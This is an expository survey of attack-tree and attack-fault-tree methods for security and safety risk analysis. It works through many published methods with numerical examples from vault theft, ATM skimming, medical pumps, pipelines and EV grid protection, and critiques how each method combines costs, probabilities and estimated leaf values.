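Golany and colleagues point out that neither of their best policies follows the common practice of dividing money proportionally. Here the proportional split is slightly worse than the best choice against random incidents and far worse against an attacker who compares the paths.

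The company may also want to know how many hours to spend on defense in total. If it spends 0, 20 or 40 hours in the best way, the attacker needs at least 10, 30 or 40 hours, respectively. The first 20 hours of defense add 20 hours to the attack, and the next 20 add only 10. These pairs are points on a Pareto front between the defender's hours and the attacker's. Copae's master's thesis, *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes*, compares ways of computing such fronts. Working upward from the leaves is fastest for trees without shared steps, and binary decision diagrams are most efficient for trees that have them.

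### What the attacker wants

The 30-hour figure is useful only if the company knows something about how long its attackers will keep trying. Strengthening path A stops attackers willing to spend at least 10 hours but less than 30. More patient attackers still get in, and less patient ones would have failed anyway.

Some attackers care more about money or the risk of getting caught than about time. *Pareto efficient solutions of attack defence trees* (Aslanyan and Nielson, 2015) computes the whole Pareto front over several such measures, which is safer for a defender who does not know what the attacker values.

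Another approach avoids guessing the attacker's motives. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (2022) concerns skilled intruders who work their way into a system over a long period. It proposes replacing the attacker's payoffs with the defender's own losses, as if the attacker wanted to do as much harm as possible. An attacker with other goals cannot do more harm than that, so the calculated loss is an upper bound. However, the defender may spend money defending against attacks that nobody wants to carry out, and the bound covers only the attacks in the model.

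### Attacks missing from the tree

Suppose the network also has a path C, which takes 12 hours and which nobody at the company has noticed. Before the upgrade this did not matter, because path A was quicker. After the company strengthens A, the quickest attack takes 30 hours according to the tree, but an attacker could use C and finish in 12. The upgrade therefore adds only two hours of protection, not the 20 that the company expects. Omissions matter more as the known paths get stronger. Kordy and colleagues say that their tree for the data company is obviously incomplete and that analysts can easily extend it, but analysts can add only the attacks they have thought of.

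A defense can also give attackers a new way in. At the data company, security guards make it harder to get past the locks, but a guard usually has the keys to every room, so an attacker may bribe the guard, overpower them or steal the keys. In an attack-defense tree, a defense can never make an attack easier, because defeating it only puts the attacker back where they would have been without it. Suppose forcing the locks takes 10 hours and bribing the guard takes 2. The tree gives a total of 12 hours, but a bribed guard can open the doors, so the attack takes 2 hours and the company would be safer without the guard. To catch the problem, an analyst has to draw one tree with the guard and one without, and include "get the keys from the guard" as a separate attack in the first.

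### What each side can see

The budget method assumes that the attacker knows every path, how much effort it takes and which defenses are in place. Suppose two paths take 10 hours each, and the company secretly adds 20 hours to one of them. An attacker who sees the change needs 10 hours, but one who doesn't picks the slower path half the time and needs 20 hours on average. The tree gives 10 hours in both cases, so it doesn't measure the value of secrecy.

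Attackers' ignorance can even reverse the choice between strengthening path A and path B. If an attacker has never heard of path A, strengthening it does nothing, while strengthening B raises the time they need from 30 hours to 50. When a fraction q of attackers know about A, the average time is 30 hours if the company strengthens A and 50 − 40q hours if it strengthens B. Strengthening B is therefore better on average if fewer than half of them know about A. Relying on their ignorance is risky because attackers can do research, as Brown and Cox emphasize, and one who finds path A can tell the others.

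Game theory can represent moves that the other player does not see, but *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* points out that the best strategy then depends on guesses about what the other player has done. A worst-case calculation avoids those guesses by assuming that the attacker sees everything, so it understates the cost to most real attackers.

The defender's knowledge is limited too. If path A really takes an attacker 35 hours instead of 10, path B, at 30 hours, was the quickest path all along, and the 20 hours the company added to A made no difference to an attacker who compares the two.

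## How can random faults and deliberate attacks be put in one tree?

An attacker does not always have to do all the work. A thief who wants to empty a bank vault needs the alarm off and the vault open, and either can happen by accident. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024), in *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes*, uses this example to introduce attack-fault trees, in which some leaves are random failures and others are attack steps. Here is a simplified version:

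- Vault open with no alarm (AND)
  - Alarm off (OR)
    - Power failure: fault
    - Thief cuts the power: attack step
  - Vault open (OR)
    - Staff forget to close it: fault
    - Thief cracks it: attack step

The tree has four minimal cut sets. One contains only faults, one contains only attack steps, and two need both a fault and an attack step. Separate fault and attack trees would not include those two.

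A tree that combines faults and attacks is easy to draw but hard to quantify, because faults have probabilities while attack steps usually have costs or difficulties. A 2% chance of a power failure can't be meaningfully multiplied by the $5,000 it costs to crack a vault. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) compares 14 methods for analyzing faults and attacks together. Seven of them build on fault trees and attack trees, and those seven handle the two kinds of number in different ways.

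### Giving everything a probability

Fovino, Masera and De Cian proposed the simplest solution in 2009. They attach an attack tree underneath a leaf of a fault tree, because an attacker may be able to cause a failure that can also happen by accident. The analyst gives every attack step a probability and calculates the probability of the top event as in any fault tree. They tried the method on a toxic spill at a chemical plant, using a tree with eight gates.

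The method shows how an attack can cause a fault, but Kolb and colleagues note that it has no clear way to show an attack that depends on a fault. It also assumes that the leaves are independent, which is a poor assumption for the steps of one attack. Steiner and Liggesmeyer point out in *Qualitative and Quantitative Analysis of CFTs Taking Security Causes into Account* that an attacker who succeeds at one step will most probably try the next.

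Suppose that over a long weekend the power fails with a probability of 0.02 and the staff leave the vault open with a probability of 0.01. A thief turns up with a probability of 0.05, always manages to cut the power, and cracks the vault 80% of the time. An analyst who puts 0.05 on "cuts the power" and 0.04 on "cracks it" gets

(1 − 0.98 × 0.95) × (1 − 0.99 × 0.96) = 0.0034.

But the thief who cuts the power is the same one who cracks the vault. With a thief present, the alarm is certainly off and the vault is open with a probability of 0.802, so the correct figure is

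0.05 × 0.802 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.040,

about twelve times higher. Steiner and Liggesmeyer therefore think it makes more sense to give a probability to a whole attack than to each of its steps.

### Keeping two scales apart

They doubt that anybody can estimate such probabilities well, since companies rarely publish successful attacks and an attacker's motives and resources are hard to know. So they keep probabilities for faults and rate attack steps as low, medium or high likelihood. The probabilities combine as in any fault tree, while an AND gate takes the lowest rating and an OR gate the highest. If cutting the power rates high and cracking the vault rates medium, the bank's cut sets look like this:

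| Minimal cut set | Probability of the faults | Rating of the attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| Power failure, vault left open | 0.0002 | none needed |
| Power failure, thief cracks vault | 0.02 | medium |
| Thief cuts power, vault left open | 0.01 | high |
| Thief cuts power, thief cracks vault | none needed | medium |

The list is informative, but a single probability and rating for the top event are not. Steiner and Liggesmeyer combine the cut sets, which here gives a probability of 0.03 and a rating of high. Applying the same rules gate by gate up the tree gives 0.0002 and medium. The smaller probability leaves out the cut sets that mix faults and attack steps. The larger one includes them but assumes that the thief is certain to carry out the attack steps. The method therefore fails Mauw and Oostdijk's requirement for ordinary attack trees, that both ways of calculating give the same answer.

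The problem does not arise in Steiner and Liggesmeyer's example, which has no mixed cut sets. The example is a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves painkillers, and the top event is a wrong dose with no alarm. Six of the seven cut sets are accidents, with a combined probability of about 1 in 10 million. The seventh is an attack, modeled on a flaw found in a real pump, in which somebody plugs a cable into the network port and logs in without a password. Both steps are rated high. An engineer who looked only at the accident probability would conclude that the pump was extremely safe.

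Steiner and Liggesmeyer advise designers to remove cut sets that contain only attack steps by adding a safeguard that can fail only at random. The attack then works only when the safeguard has failed, so the attack's probability cannot exceed that of the fault. If the safeguard fails in one pump in 1,000, the limit is 0.001. Whether this limit holds depends on what the attacker knows about the fault.

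### Simulating the attack over time

Other methods model faults and attacks on a common time scale. In *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017), which gave attack-fault trees their name, Kumar and Stoelinga translate each leaf and gate into a timed automaton, a model that moves between states such as "waiting", "under way" and "done" after fixed or random delays. In the bank tree, the automaton for "cuts the power" would signal the gate above it when the thief finished, and the automaton for "power failure" would do so at a random moment.

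A computer then runs the whole network many times and counts how often the top event occurs. Because the leaves can also carry costs and damage, Kumar and Stoelinga can find the most likely attack within a given time or budget, the expected damage, or the attack step that most affects the result. They applied the method to three cases, the largest with 24 gates.

This flexibility requires more computing time, since the number of combined states grows quickly with the size of the tree. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg also objects that the metrics are never defined separately from the automata, which makes it hard to tell whether a result measures what the analyst wanted. *Parametric Analyses of Attack-Fault Trees* (2019) presents a later variant that leaves some of the times and costs as unknowns and calculates which values would make a successful attack possible. That suits an analyst who does not know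 the attacker's budget, but the variant leaves out probabilities.

Boolean-logic-driven Markov processes, an extension of fault trees that researchers later adapted to security, also model how events unfold over time. Each leaf switches between modes at random, for example from working to failed and back after a repair. An attack step goes from idle to active to successful. Triggers connect the leaves, so that the thief starts on the vault only once the alarm is off. The analyst can then calculate the average time until an attack succeeds, its chance of success by a certain date, and the most likely sequences of events.

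Both methods show how well a given plan of attack works, but an attacker can choose among plans and may switch after noticing that something has failed.

### What the attacker can see

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg gives each fault a probability and each attack step a cost, without converting one into the other. An attack step always succeeds if the attacker pays for it. To model a step that may fail, the analyst uses an AND gate to join it to a fault that the attacker cannot see beforehand. The result is a Pareto front of cost against probability of success.

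The calculation also depends on which faults the attacker can observe before choosing each step. A strategy is then a rule that gives the attacker's steps for every combination of faults they might see.

Suppose a system has two components, and disabling either one shuts down the system. A component is disabled only if it fails randomly, with probability 0.5, and the attacker also spends 10 to attack it. An attacker who doesn't know which components have failed can attack one for 10 and succeed with probability 0.5. Attacking both costs 20 and succeeds unless neither component has failed, so the probability of success is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

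An attacker who sees the failures first can do better by attacking one failed component, if there is one, and otherwise going home. This also succeeds with a probability of 0.75, but it never costs more than 10. One time in four the attacker spends nothing, so the average cost is 7.5. The table adds an attacker who can see only one of the components, whose figures follow from the same assumptions:

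| What the attacker sees first | Plan | Chance of success | Highest cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Attack one component | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Nothing | Attack both | 0.75 | 20 | 20 |
| Whether component 1 has failed | Attack 1 if it has, otherwise attack 2 | 0.75 | 10 | 10 |
| Whether each has failed | Attack a failed one, if any | 0.75 | 10 | 7.5 |

So hiding failures lowers the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.5 for an attacker who can spend no more than 10. But the defender has to hide both components, because such an attacker still has a 0.75 chance if they can see whether one of them has failed.

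Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg distinguishes the highest cost from the average because the highest matters to an attacker with a fixed budget and one target, while the average matters to one who attacks many similar systems and can skip some of them. An attacker who sees both components and ignores a third of the systems succeeds against half of them at an average cost of 5, while a blind attacker has an average cost of 10 for the same success rate.

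The same issue arises with the pump's safeguard, which limits an attacker to a 0.001 chance of success only if they attack a single pump without knowing whether its safeguard works. An attacker who can see which safeguards are out of order and has access to 1,000 pumps has a 0.63 probability of finding at least one unprotected pump. The same applies to an attacker who can keep checking one pump over a long period. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's model covers a single round of faults, so it does not include attackers who wait for a better opportunity.

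### Calculating the Pareto front

Even the small system has 256 strategies for an attacker who sees both components, because there are four combinations of faults and four possible responses to each. To avoid checking them all, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg uses a binary decision diagram. The diagram has to ask about a fault before any attack step that the attacker chooses after seeing it. The calculation works backward as it does for a single cost, but keeps a list of pairs (chance of success, cost) at each question:

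- At an attack step, the list contains the pairs from both branches, with the cost of the step added to those from the "yes" branch.
- At a fault with probability π, each pair from the "yes" branch combines with each pair from the "no" branch. The new chance is π × (chance if the fault happens) + (1 − π) × (chance if it does not). The new cost is the larger of the two costs, or their weighted average if the attacker cares about average cost.
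- After each question, the calculation drops every pair that another pair beats.

In the example, if neither component has failed, the only useful pair is (0, 0). If at least one has failed, the useful pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 10). Suppose the diagram tests component 1 first. If component 1 has failed, the attacker can get (1, 10) whatever the state of component 2. If component 1 is working, the best pair is (0.5, 10), because the result then depends on component 2. Together these give 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 at a maximum cost of 10.

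Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg proves that this always gives the correct front, then applies it to an oil pipeline that Kumar and Stoelinga had analyzed before. Oil can leak if the pipeline fails and its protection then fails too, or if a pipeline failure coincides with an attack on the control system. The tree has 50 nodes and more than two billion possible strategies, but the diagram has only 66 nodes and the analysis takes 80 milliseconds. Four strategies are worth considering for an attacker with a fixed budget. The costs are times, apparently in days, since an attacker whom the defenders detect waits 30 days before trying again:

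| Attacker's time | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21% |
| 346 | 0.40% |
| 541 | 5.4% |
| 546 | 100% |

The first row is the risk from accidents alone. An attacker who spends nearly a year barely doubles it, but one who can spend 546 days is certain to succeed. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg concludes that an attacker will usually choose the last option unless they have a hard limit on time. The jump from 5.4% to 100% depends on a difference of less than 1% in total time, and the times on the leaves are surely less accurate than that. It also depends on the assumption that an attack step always works once the attacker has put in the time. The more reliable conclusion seems to be that an attacker with a year and a half does not need a random fault to succeed. The method does not yet handle uncertain leaf values, which Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg leaves to future work.

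### Adding defenses

An attack-fault-defense tree includes defenses, as an attack-defense tree does, but both random faults and attacks can disable them. The list of minimal cut sets depends on which defenses are switched on, so a tree with n defenses has 2ⁿ lists, one for each combination.

Soltani, Ozceylan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Security Dependencies for Gridshield*, apply such trees to a system that stops electric cars from overloading the power grid when many of them charge at once. A Gridshield sender watches the load on a critical piece of equipment and tells the chargers by radio to reduce their power if it gets too high. It is a last resort behind the load management that charging stations already have. The team built the tree with experts from several fields and counted the single points of failure, meaning cut sets with only one element:

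| Defenses switched on | Single points of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Plausibility check on sensor readings | 9 |
| Gridshield | 5 |
| Both | 3 |

Gridshield removes eleven of the original twelve but adds four of its own. One of the four is a physical attack on its sensor, which takes little effort and doesn't depend on an accident. With the plausibility check on, the attack works only if the check also fails, which the experts consider unlikely. Steiner and Liggesmeyer recommend this kind of change. The other three are a software bug, a human error and an insider attack, all in Gridshield itself.

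The insider attack is possible because the designers wanted to update the modules remotely. Removing remote access would remove the attack from the tree, but somebody would then have to visit every charger to update it. The team kept remote access and added controls and monitoring. Soltani and colleagues also write that an insider could do harm only if the ordinary load management failed at the same time. That is hard to reconcile with calling the insider attack a single point of failure.

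For a rough quantitative analysis, experts rated the probability of each fault and the effort of each attack step as low, medium or high. A cut set gets the probability of its rarest fault and the effort of its hardest step. Soltani and colleagues do not turn the ratings into numbers, because a rule such as "low plus low equals medium" would be arbitrary. But their approach gives a cut set with two medium-probability faults the same probability rating as one with ten. If more receivers have to fail before the grid is in danger, the number of cut sets can rise while their ratings stay the same, so a safer system can look worse. Soltani and colleagues advise always looking at the size of the cut sets too.

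Soltani, Diale and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, use such a tree to analyze a cloud service from Ascentio Technologies in Argentina that satellite operators use to send commands and receive data. Of the tree's 22 cut sets, 16 have at least one effective defense, and segmentation alone counters ten of them. The other six, which include insider attacks, human error and malware, have no effective defense. The tree doesn't include probabilities or costs, so it shows which cut sets lack a defense but not which to address first.

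Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, propose a language for asking questions about both trees, such as whether two human errors are always enough to corrupt incoming satellite data even with every defense on. They leave building a tool to answer such questions for future work. Another extension, *AFMT*, adds maintenance and again uses an oil pipeline as its case study.

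### Building the trees automatically

People drew all of these trees by hand. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFT-GT, a set of programs that generates most of an attack-fault tree from a running system. The test case is a drone that could crash into somebody. Safety experts write the fault trees by hand and mark the events that an attacker could also cause. The programs then identify which components exchange data and which software packages they use, search a public database for known vulnerabilities in those packages, and attach the matching ones to the marked events. Tree fragments that security experts wrote beforehand fill in the steps between a vulnerability and its effect on the drone.

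The drone's control system has 21 components and uses 265 packages, and the search found 77 relevant vulnerabilities. Three fault trees with between 11 and 33 nodes grew into attack-fault trees with 38, 926 and 1,845 nodes. The whole process took about 15 minutes, mostly to search the database, and analyzing each finished tree took less than four seconds. The larger trees probably have too many nodes, because part of the search matches words in vulnerability descriptions, and Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge that this produces false matches.

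SAFT-GT puts faults and attacks on one scale, as Fovino and colleagues did. It treats a published score for how likely a vulnerability is to be exploited as a probability over 30 days, then converts it into a constant rate, like the failure rate of a machine part. A score of 0.1 becomes an average of about 285 days until exploitation. If any one of 20 such vulnerabilities is enough to cause the failure, the average falls to about 14 days, as though somebody were working on all 20 at once. Fault trees treat OR gates this way, so every vulnerability wrongly matched to the drone makes it look less safe.

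Pekaric and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine random failures with deliberate attacks, so they advise against treating the results as predictions. They use the results only to compare versions of the same system, such as before and after a software update. Comparing versions cancels some errors, but not those that affect only one version.

They also presented SAFT-GT to seven researchers, some of whom had worked as consultants in industry. Six rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant. One considered it applicable and the other six were neutral. Five were neutral on whether combining the two kinds of tree is relevant in practice. The experts did not use the software. One doubted that anybody should rely on the calculated figures, since many successful attacks go unrecorded. Pekaric and colleagues nevertheless say the study confirmed practical applicability, which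 seems too generous given the six neutral answers.

### Small examples and locked doors

Large examples have long been lacking. Kolb and colleagues found no large case study for any of the 14 methods they reviewed, although there are many for fault trees and attack trees separately. None of the examples they list has more than 24 gates or components. The pipeline, one of the most realistic, was first an example for Boolean-logic-driven Markov processes. Kumar and Stoelinga, and later Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, reused it. SAFT-GT shows that a computer can build and analyze much larger trees, but nobody has checked its 1,845-node tree by hand for mistakes.

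Kolb and colleagues also found that the methods all merged existing gates and measures, and that none introduced new ones for the ways safety and security affect each other. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's Pareto front is a later measure that needs both kinds of leaf, but it compares the attacker's cost with the chance of failure. It does not show how much safety a defender gives up for more security.

The standard example of that conflict is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire. Ordinary fault trees and attack trees cannot represent it, because in them an extra event never prevents the top event, whereas unlocking the door prevents one disaster and allows another. Kolb and colleagues also consider three other relationships, which are independence, one event always causing another, and two events that do harm only together. Only five of the 14 methods can represent all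 four.

A tree that combines faults and attacks under a single top event can count very different harms as the same event. Suppose a locked door has an annual probability of 0.0005 of trapping somebody in a fire, and an unlocked one has an annual probability of 0.02 of letting in a burglar. If the only top event is "something bad happens in the house", locking the door looks better because 0.0005 is 40 times smaller than 0.02, even though one harm is a death and the other is a stolen television. Kolb and colleagues suggest giving such trees two top events, one for safety and one for security, which would at least keep the two probabilities separate.

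## Where do the numbers on attack-tree leaves come from?

Most of the numbers on the attack trees so far were made up to show how the calculations work. An analyst protecting a real cash machine or network has to replace them with estimates. An engineer filling in a fault tree can usually look up how often similar parts have failed, but no handbook lists how often burglars succeed in bribing a guard.

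### Why attack steps are harder to estimate than part failures

Few attacks of any one kind are on record, partly because victims keep quiet about them. Fraile, Ford and colleagues explain in *Using attack-defense trees to analyze threats and countermeasures in an ATM* that companies and governments fear for their reputation and don't want to show other criminals what works. Existing records also tend to leave out failed attempts. If a police file lists 12 burglars who got through a certain type of door, the success rate could be 12 in 12 or 12 in 1,000, depending on how many others failed.

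Attackers also learn, so a leaf's value can change while the target stays the same. Suppose one burglar in 20 can open a certain lock. After somebody posts a video showing how to do it, perhaps half can. Announcing a defense can have a similar effect. If a bank says that it checks its card slots for hidden readers every morning, thieves may start installing them at noon, and last year's thefts no longer show how often they will succeed. A flaw that only the attacker knows about leaves no record until somebody uses it.

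Some leaves are hard to assign a number to because it is unclear what they stand for. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) discusses a published tree about an industrial control system whose nodes include "Unavailable Network", "Database" and "Workstation". Probabilities apply to events, such as somebody copying the database this year or an attempt to copy it succeeding, not to the database itself. Those two events have different probabilities, so an analyst has to know which one belongs on the leaf.

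### Asking an expert about a cash machine

The most common method is to ask somebody with experience. Fraile and colleagues did this for a cash machine at a gas station. Their team had two security experts from industry and two academics. One of the industry experts gave a probability for every leaf, and the rest of the team reviewed the figures.

One branch of the tree is card skimming, in which thieves hide a reader in the machine and copy customers' cards. The expert put the chance of installing the reader at 0.85 and of copying the card afterward at 1. Two defenses were in place: chip cards, which stop the attack with a probability of 0.2, and contactless use of the machine, which stops it with a probability of 0.6. At least one of them works with a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68, so the likelihood of skimming is

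0.85 × 1 × (1 − 0.68) = 0.272.

Fraile and colleagues estimated from industry records and surveys that the figure should be about 0.3, and they regard its small difference from the tree's result as a sign that the tree and its values are sound. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their procedure was to revise the tree or the leaves whenever the two figures disagreed. Agreement on the product also doesn't confirm the individual leaf values, since 0.4 for installing the reader and 0.68 for getting past the defenses would give the same result.

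Fraile and colleagues also don't give a time period for the 0.3, so it is unclear what it measures. A later study using the same European crime report put skimming at 0.0172 per machine per year, about 17 times lower, though both figures could be right if they measure different things.

The team found that figures for whole types of attack, such as skimming, were often easier to get than figures for the individual steps. The work took the four of them six days, and the case owner spent another ten days preparing documents and data.

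Expert estimates are also imprecise. Jürgenson and Willemson's *Processing Multi-Parameter Attacktrees with Estimated Parameter Values* cites a list of threats for which experts gave probabilities only to the nearest 0.1, even for simple events such as an outsider attempting to get into a system. If an expert rates each of an attack's three steps at 0.1, the product is 0.001. But each 0.1 could be rounded from anything between 0.05 and 0.15, so the true product could be anything from 0.0001 to 0.0034.

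### Testing the defenses

A company can also hire people to attack it. Fraile and colleagues describe a 2001 project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which a team played a well-funded opponent such as a foreign intelligence service. The team looked for weaknesses, drew up an attack tree and carried out its plan undetected. It then gave the tree to DARPA, which improved its defenses. Fraile and colleagues say that many companies cannot afford such an exercise.

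Tests measure success rates directly, but from small samples. Suppose testers phone 20 employees, pretend to be from the IT department, and get a password from six of them. The leaf value is 0.3, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.54. If all 20 employees refuse, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. The result depends on how good the testers are, and it goes out of date as soon as the company trains its staff in response.

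### Working backward from whole attacks

Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018) say in *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* that breaking an attack into smaller steps often makes it harder to estimate in practice, although analysts often assume it makes it easier. For example, a bank may know how often thieves skim cards but not how often they use a particular kind of skimmer.

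One method lets the analyst enter whatever is known, at any level of the tree, and a program then searches for leaf values that fit. The rules for the AND and OR gates are hard constraints, which the program must satisfy. Statistics and expert beliefs are soft constraints, which it may relax if they conflict.

They try it on cash-machine fraud in Lisbon, with data that they describe as illustrative. The city has 300 machines and had 83 reported frauds from 2010 to 2015, so the yearly probability per machine is 83 / (300 × 6) = 0.0461. For skimming alone it is 0.0172. In their tree, skimming requires installing the skimmer and then cloning the card, so the program has one known product and two unknown factors. Two versions of the program, with the same inputs, gave these answers:

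| | Install skimmer | Clone card | Skimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 0.5 | 0.0344 | 0.0172 |
| Second program | 0.0973 | 0.1768 | 0.0172 |

Both solutions are correct, and there are infinitely many others. Given only the statistics, the first program assigned exactly 0.5 to six leaves, which looks like a default rather than information about thieves.

Additional knowledge can narrow the possibilities. The analyst tells the program that skimming is more common than physically taking a card, which thieves do by trapping it in the slot or stealing it. Trapping has a recorded probability of 0.0094, so if s is the probability of stealing,

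1 − (1 − 0.0094)(1 − s) ≤ 0.0172,

which means that s is at most about 0.0079. With this constraint, the program's value for stealing a card falls from 0.5 to 0.0078. The constraint gives a real upper limit, but nothing in the data shows that the true value is close to it.

The analyst said that trapping a card and trapping cash are equally likely, but the records give probabilities of 0.0094 for cards and 0.0150 for cash. The first program lists the three conflicting statements and drops the 0.0150. The second uses compromise values of 0.0113 for cards and 0.0131 for cash. Buldas and colleagues acknowledge that neither program can determine which statement is wrong.

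A consistent set of values can also be wrong. Buldas and colleagues calculate 0.0461 for fraud of all kinds but enter 0.0046, a tenth of that, into the programs. The four recorded types of fraud add up to 0.0454, so the first figure seems right. Both programs still found consistent solutions, because a low probability of thieves getting access to the machine could make up the difference. The tree also multiplies the skimming figure by the chance of getting access, although the thieves in the recorded cases already had access.

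Buldas and colleagues argue that any consistent set of values is better than none, because the analyst can then vary one value at a time and see how the result changes. This seems reasonable if experts later correct the values. But someone who sees 0.5 on a leaf of a finished tree can't tell that a program filled it in because data was missing.

### Vulnerability scores and the MITRE catalog

When a leaf is a known software flaw, the analyst can look up a published score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit it in the next 30 days. These scores may not predict attacks well, and even a perfect EPSS score would give the probability that somebody somewhere exploits the flaw, which differs from the chance that an attack on a particular company succeeds.

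Many attack steps are not software flaws, so Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2024), in *How hard can it be?*, use MITRE ATT&CK instead. This is a public catalog of about 600 techniques that attackers have used in real campaigns, maintained by MITRE, a US nonprofit organization. It groups the techniques under 14 "tactics", which are goals such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. The value of a leaf is

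number of campaigns that used the technique for a tactic / number of times campaigns used any technique for that tactic.

Suppose two campaigns are on record. One got in with fake e-mails, and the other used both fake e-mails and stolen passwords. Fake e-mails account for two of the three recorded uses, so they get 2/3 and stolen passwords get 1/3.

Nicoletti and colleagues point out that these values are shares of recorded uses, not success rates. If every campaign used the same ten techniques to move around inside a network, each would get a value of 0.1, even though every attacker used it. Multiplying these values in a tree that requires all ten techniques would give a probability of one in ten billion.

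A leaf's value can depend heavily on its source. Wocao was an espionage campaign, apparently run from China, whose targets included government organizations and energy companies. One way in was through a flaw in software exposed to the internet. In the MITRE records, this technique has a value of 0.14. Nicoletti and colleagues build their tree with two specific flaws, whose EPSS scores are 0.97 and 0.27, and the OR gate takes the higher score. That makes the leaf about seven times as high, because EPSS estimates how likely somebody is to use a flaw, while the MITRE value measures how popular the technique is. The same tree contains two estimates for steps that need an expert's judgment, 0.35 for cracking a password and 0.85 for getting a user to type in a master password, and the calculation multiplies all these kinds of number together.

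Nicoletti and colleagues therefore report the negative logarithm of each result, which they call a security index, instead of a probability. They use it only to rank campaigns, with a higher index meaning a less likely campaign. Wocao's index of 184 on their default tree corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10⁸⁰, even though the campaign really happened.

Ranking has problems too. The catalog lists which techniques a campaign used but not which ones it needed, so Nicoletti and colleagues build several trees from each record. They compare Wocao with Dream Job, another espionage campaign:

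| What the attacker needs | Index for Wocao | Index for Dream Job | More likely campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| One technique per tactic | 24.5 | 26.5 | Wocao |
| Every technique, but only one variant of each | 184.0 | 129.0 | Dream Job |
| Every technique and every variant | 317.5 | 192.1 | Dream Job |
| Steps that a human analyst chose | 207.6 | 180.3 | Dream Job |

The first three trees use the same leaf values, so the order changes only because of the gates. More accurate leaf values would not be enough to determine which campaign is more likely.

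### Separating the attacker from the system

A leaf value such as "0.5 chance of picking the lock" depends on both the lock and the thief. Lenin, Willemson and Sari, in *Attacker profiling in quantitative security assessment based on attack trees*, propose estimating the properties of each separately. Each leaf gets a cost, a difficulty and a required time, which depend on the system. An attacker profile contains a budget, a skill level and the time available. An attack is feasible for a profile if the budget covers the total cost and the attacker has enough skill and time for every step.

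In the example of a thief stealing documents from a safe, finding the combination is easy and picking the lock takes a skill of 8. A thief with a skill of 5 cannot pick the lock, and the best remaining attack succeeds with a probability of 0.21. A thief with a skill of 9 can pick the lock and succeeds with a probability of 0.35. The analyst needs only one tree for both thieves. The profiles can be updated when new criminals appear, and the leaves when the office buys a new safe.

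A simple cutoff still leaves the thieves with the same success rate on any step they can both attempt. Lenin and colleagues suggest a formula for a later version, borrowed from educational testing:

p = e^(skill − difficulty) / (1 + e^(skill − difficulty)).

An attacker whose skill equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If skill is higher by 2, the probability of success is 0.88. If the defender then raises the difficulty by 1, the probability falls to 0.73, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate the whole leaf again. The formula still needs data, because somebody has to place attackers' skill and the difficulty of defenses on the same scale.

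Their program searches for the most profitable attack within the limits of each profile. It generates candidate attacks at random and may miss a feasible one, so a company cannot conclude that it is safe when the search finds nothing.

### Carrying the uncertainty up the tree

An analyst who doubts a leaf value can enter a range instead of a single number. Nicoletti and colleagues give an example in which an attacker can get into a network by exploiting one flaw at a cost of 8, by exploiting another at a cost of 3, or by stealing credentials and connecting with them for 11 + 1 = 12. The cheapest attack costs 3. Suppose an expert says that the second flaw could cost anything from 2 to 10. The analyst calculates the tree twice:

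- lowest value: min(8, 2, 12) = 2
- highest value: min(8, 10, 12) = 8

The cheapest attack costs between 2 and 8. The upper limit is 8, not 10, because the attacker would switch to the first flaw. Two calculations are enough however many leaves are uncertain, one with all the low estimates and one with all the high ones. This works because raising the cost of a step can never make the cheapest attack cheaper. Two calculations are also enough for the probability of the most likely attack. The range is a worst case, since each end assumes that every estimate is wrong in the same direction.

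Jürgenson and Willemson try to get narrower ranges by treating each estimate as a normal distribution. An expert gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, and the calculation produces a 90% range for the top of the tree. They use this method to estimate the profit of an attacker who wants a company's secrets. For the best attack, ordinary espionage, the chance of success is between 0.056 and 0.544, and the value of the secrets is between 52 and 248 million. The attacker's expected profit is between 25 and 54 million. Because the whole range is above zero, they conclude the company needs more protection.

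The calculated profit range seems much too narrow. If the secrets are worth 150 million, the middle of their range, but the chance of success is 0.056, its lowest value, the expected gain is 8.4 million. Subtracting expected penalties of about 5.5 million and a small cost leaves a profit of less than 3 million, far below the calculated lower limit of 25 million. This happens because the rule for multiplying two uncertain quantities leaves out most of the uncertainty that each contributes. The attack is still probably profitable, so the recommendation may be right, but the margin is much smaller than it appears.

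### When rough numbers are good enough

A tenfold error in a leaf often makes no difference to a decision about what to fix first. Suppose there are two ways to steal a company's customer records. An employee gives away a password with a probability of 0.3, and the password opens the records with a probability of 0.5. Alternatively, an intruder gets past the guard with a probability of 0.02 and copies the disks unnoticed with a probability of 0.05. These are made-up figures, and the table shows what happens if some of them are wrong:

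| Errors in the estimates | Password path | Break-in path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| One password leaf is ten times too high | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| Also, one break-in leaf is ten times too low | 0.015 | 0.01 |
| Also, the other break-in leaf is ten times too low | 0.015 | 0.1 |

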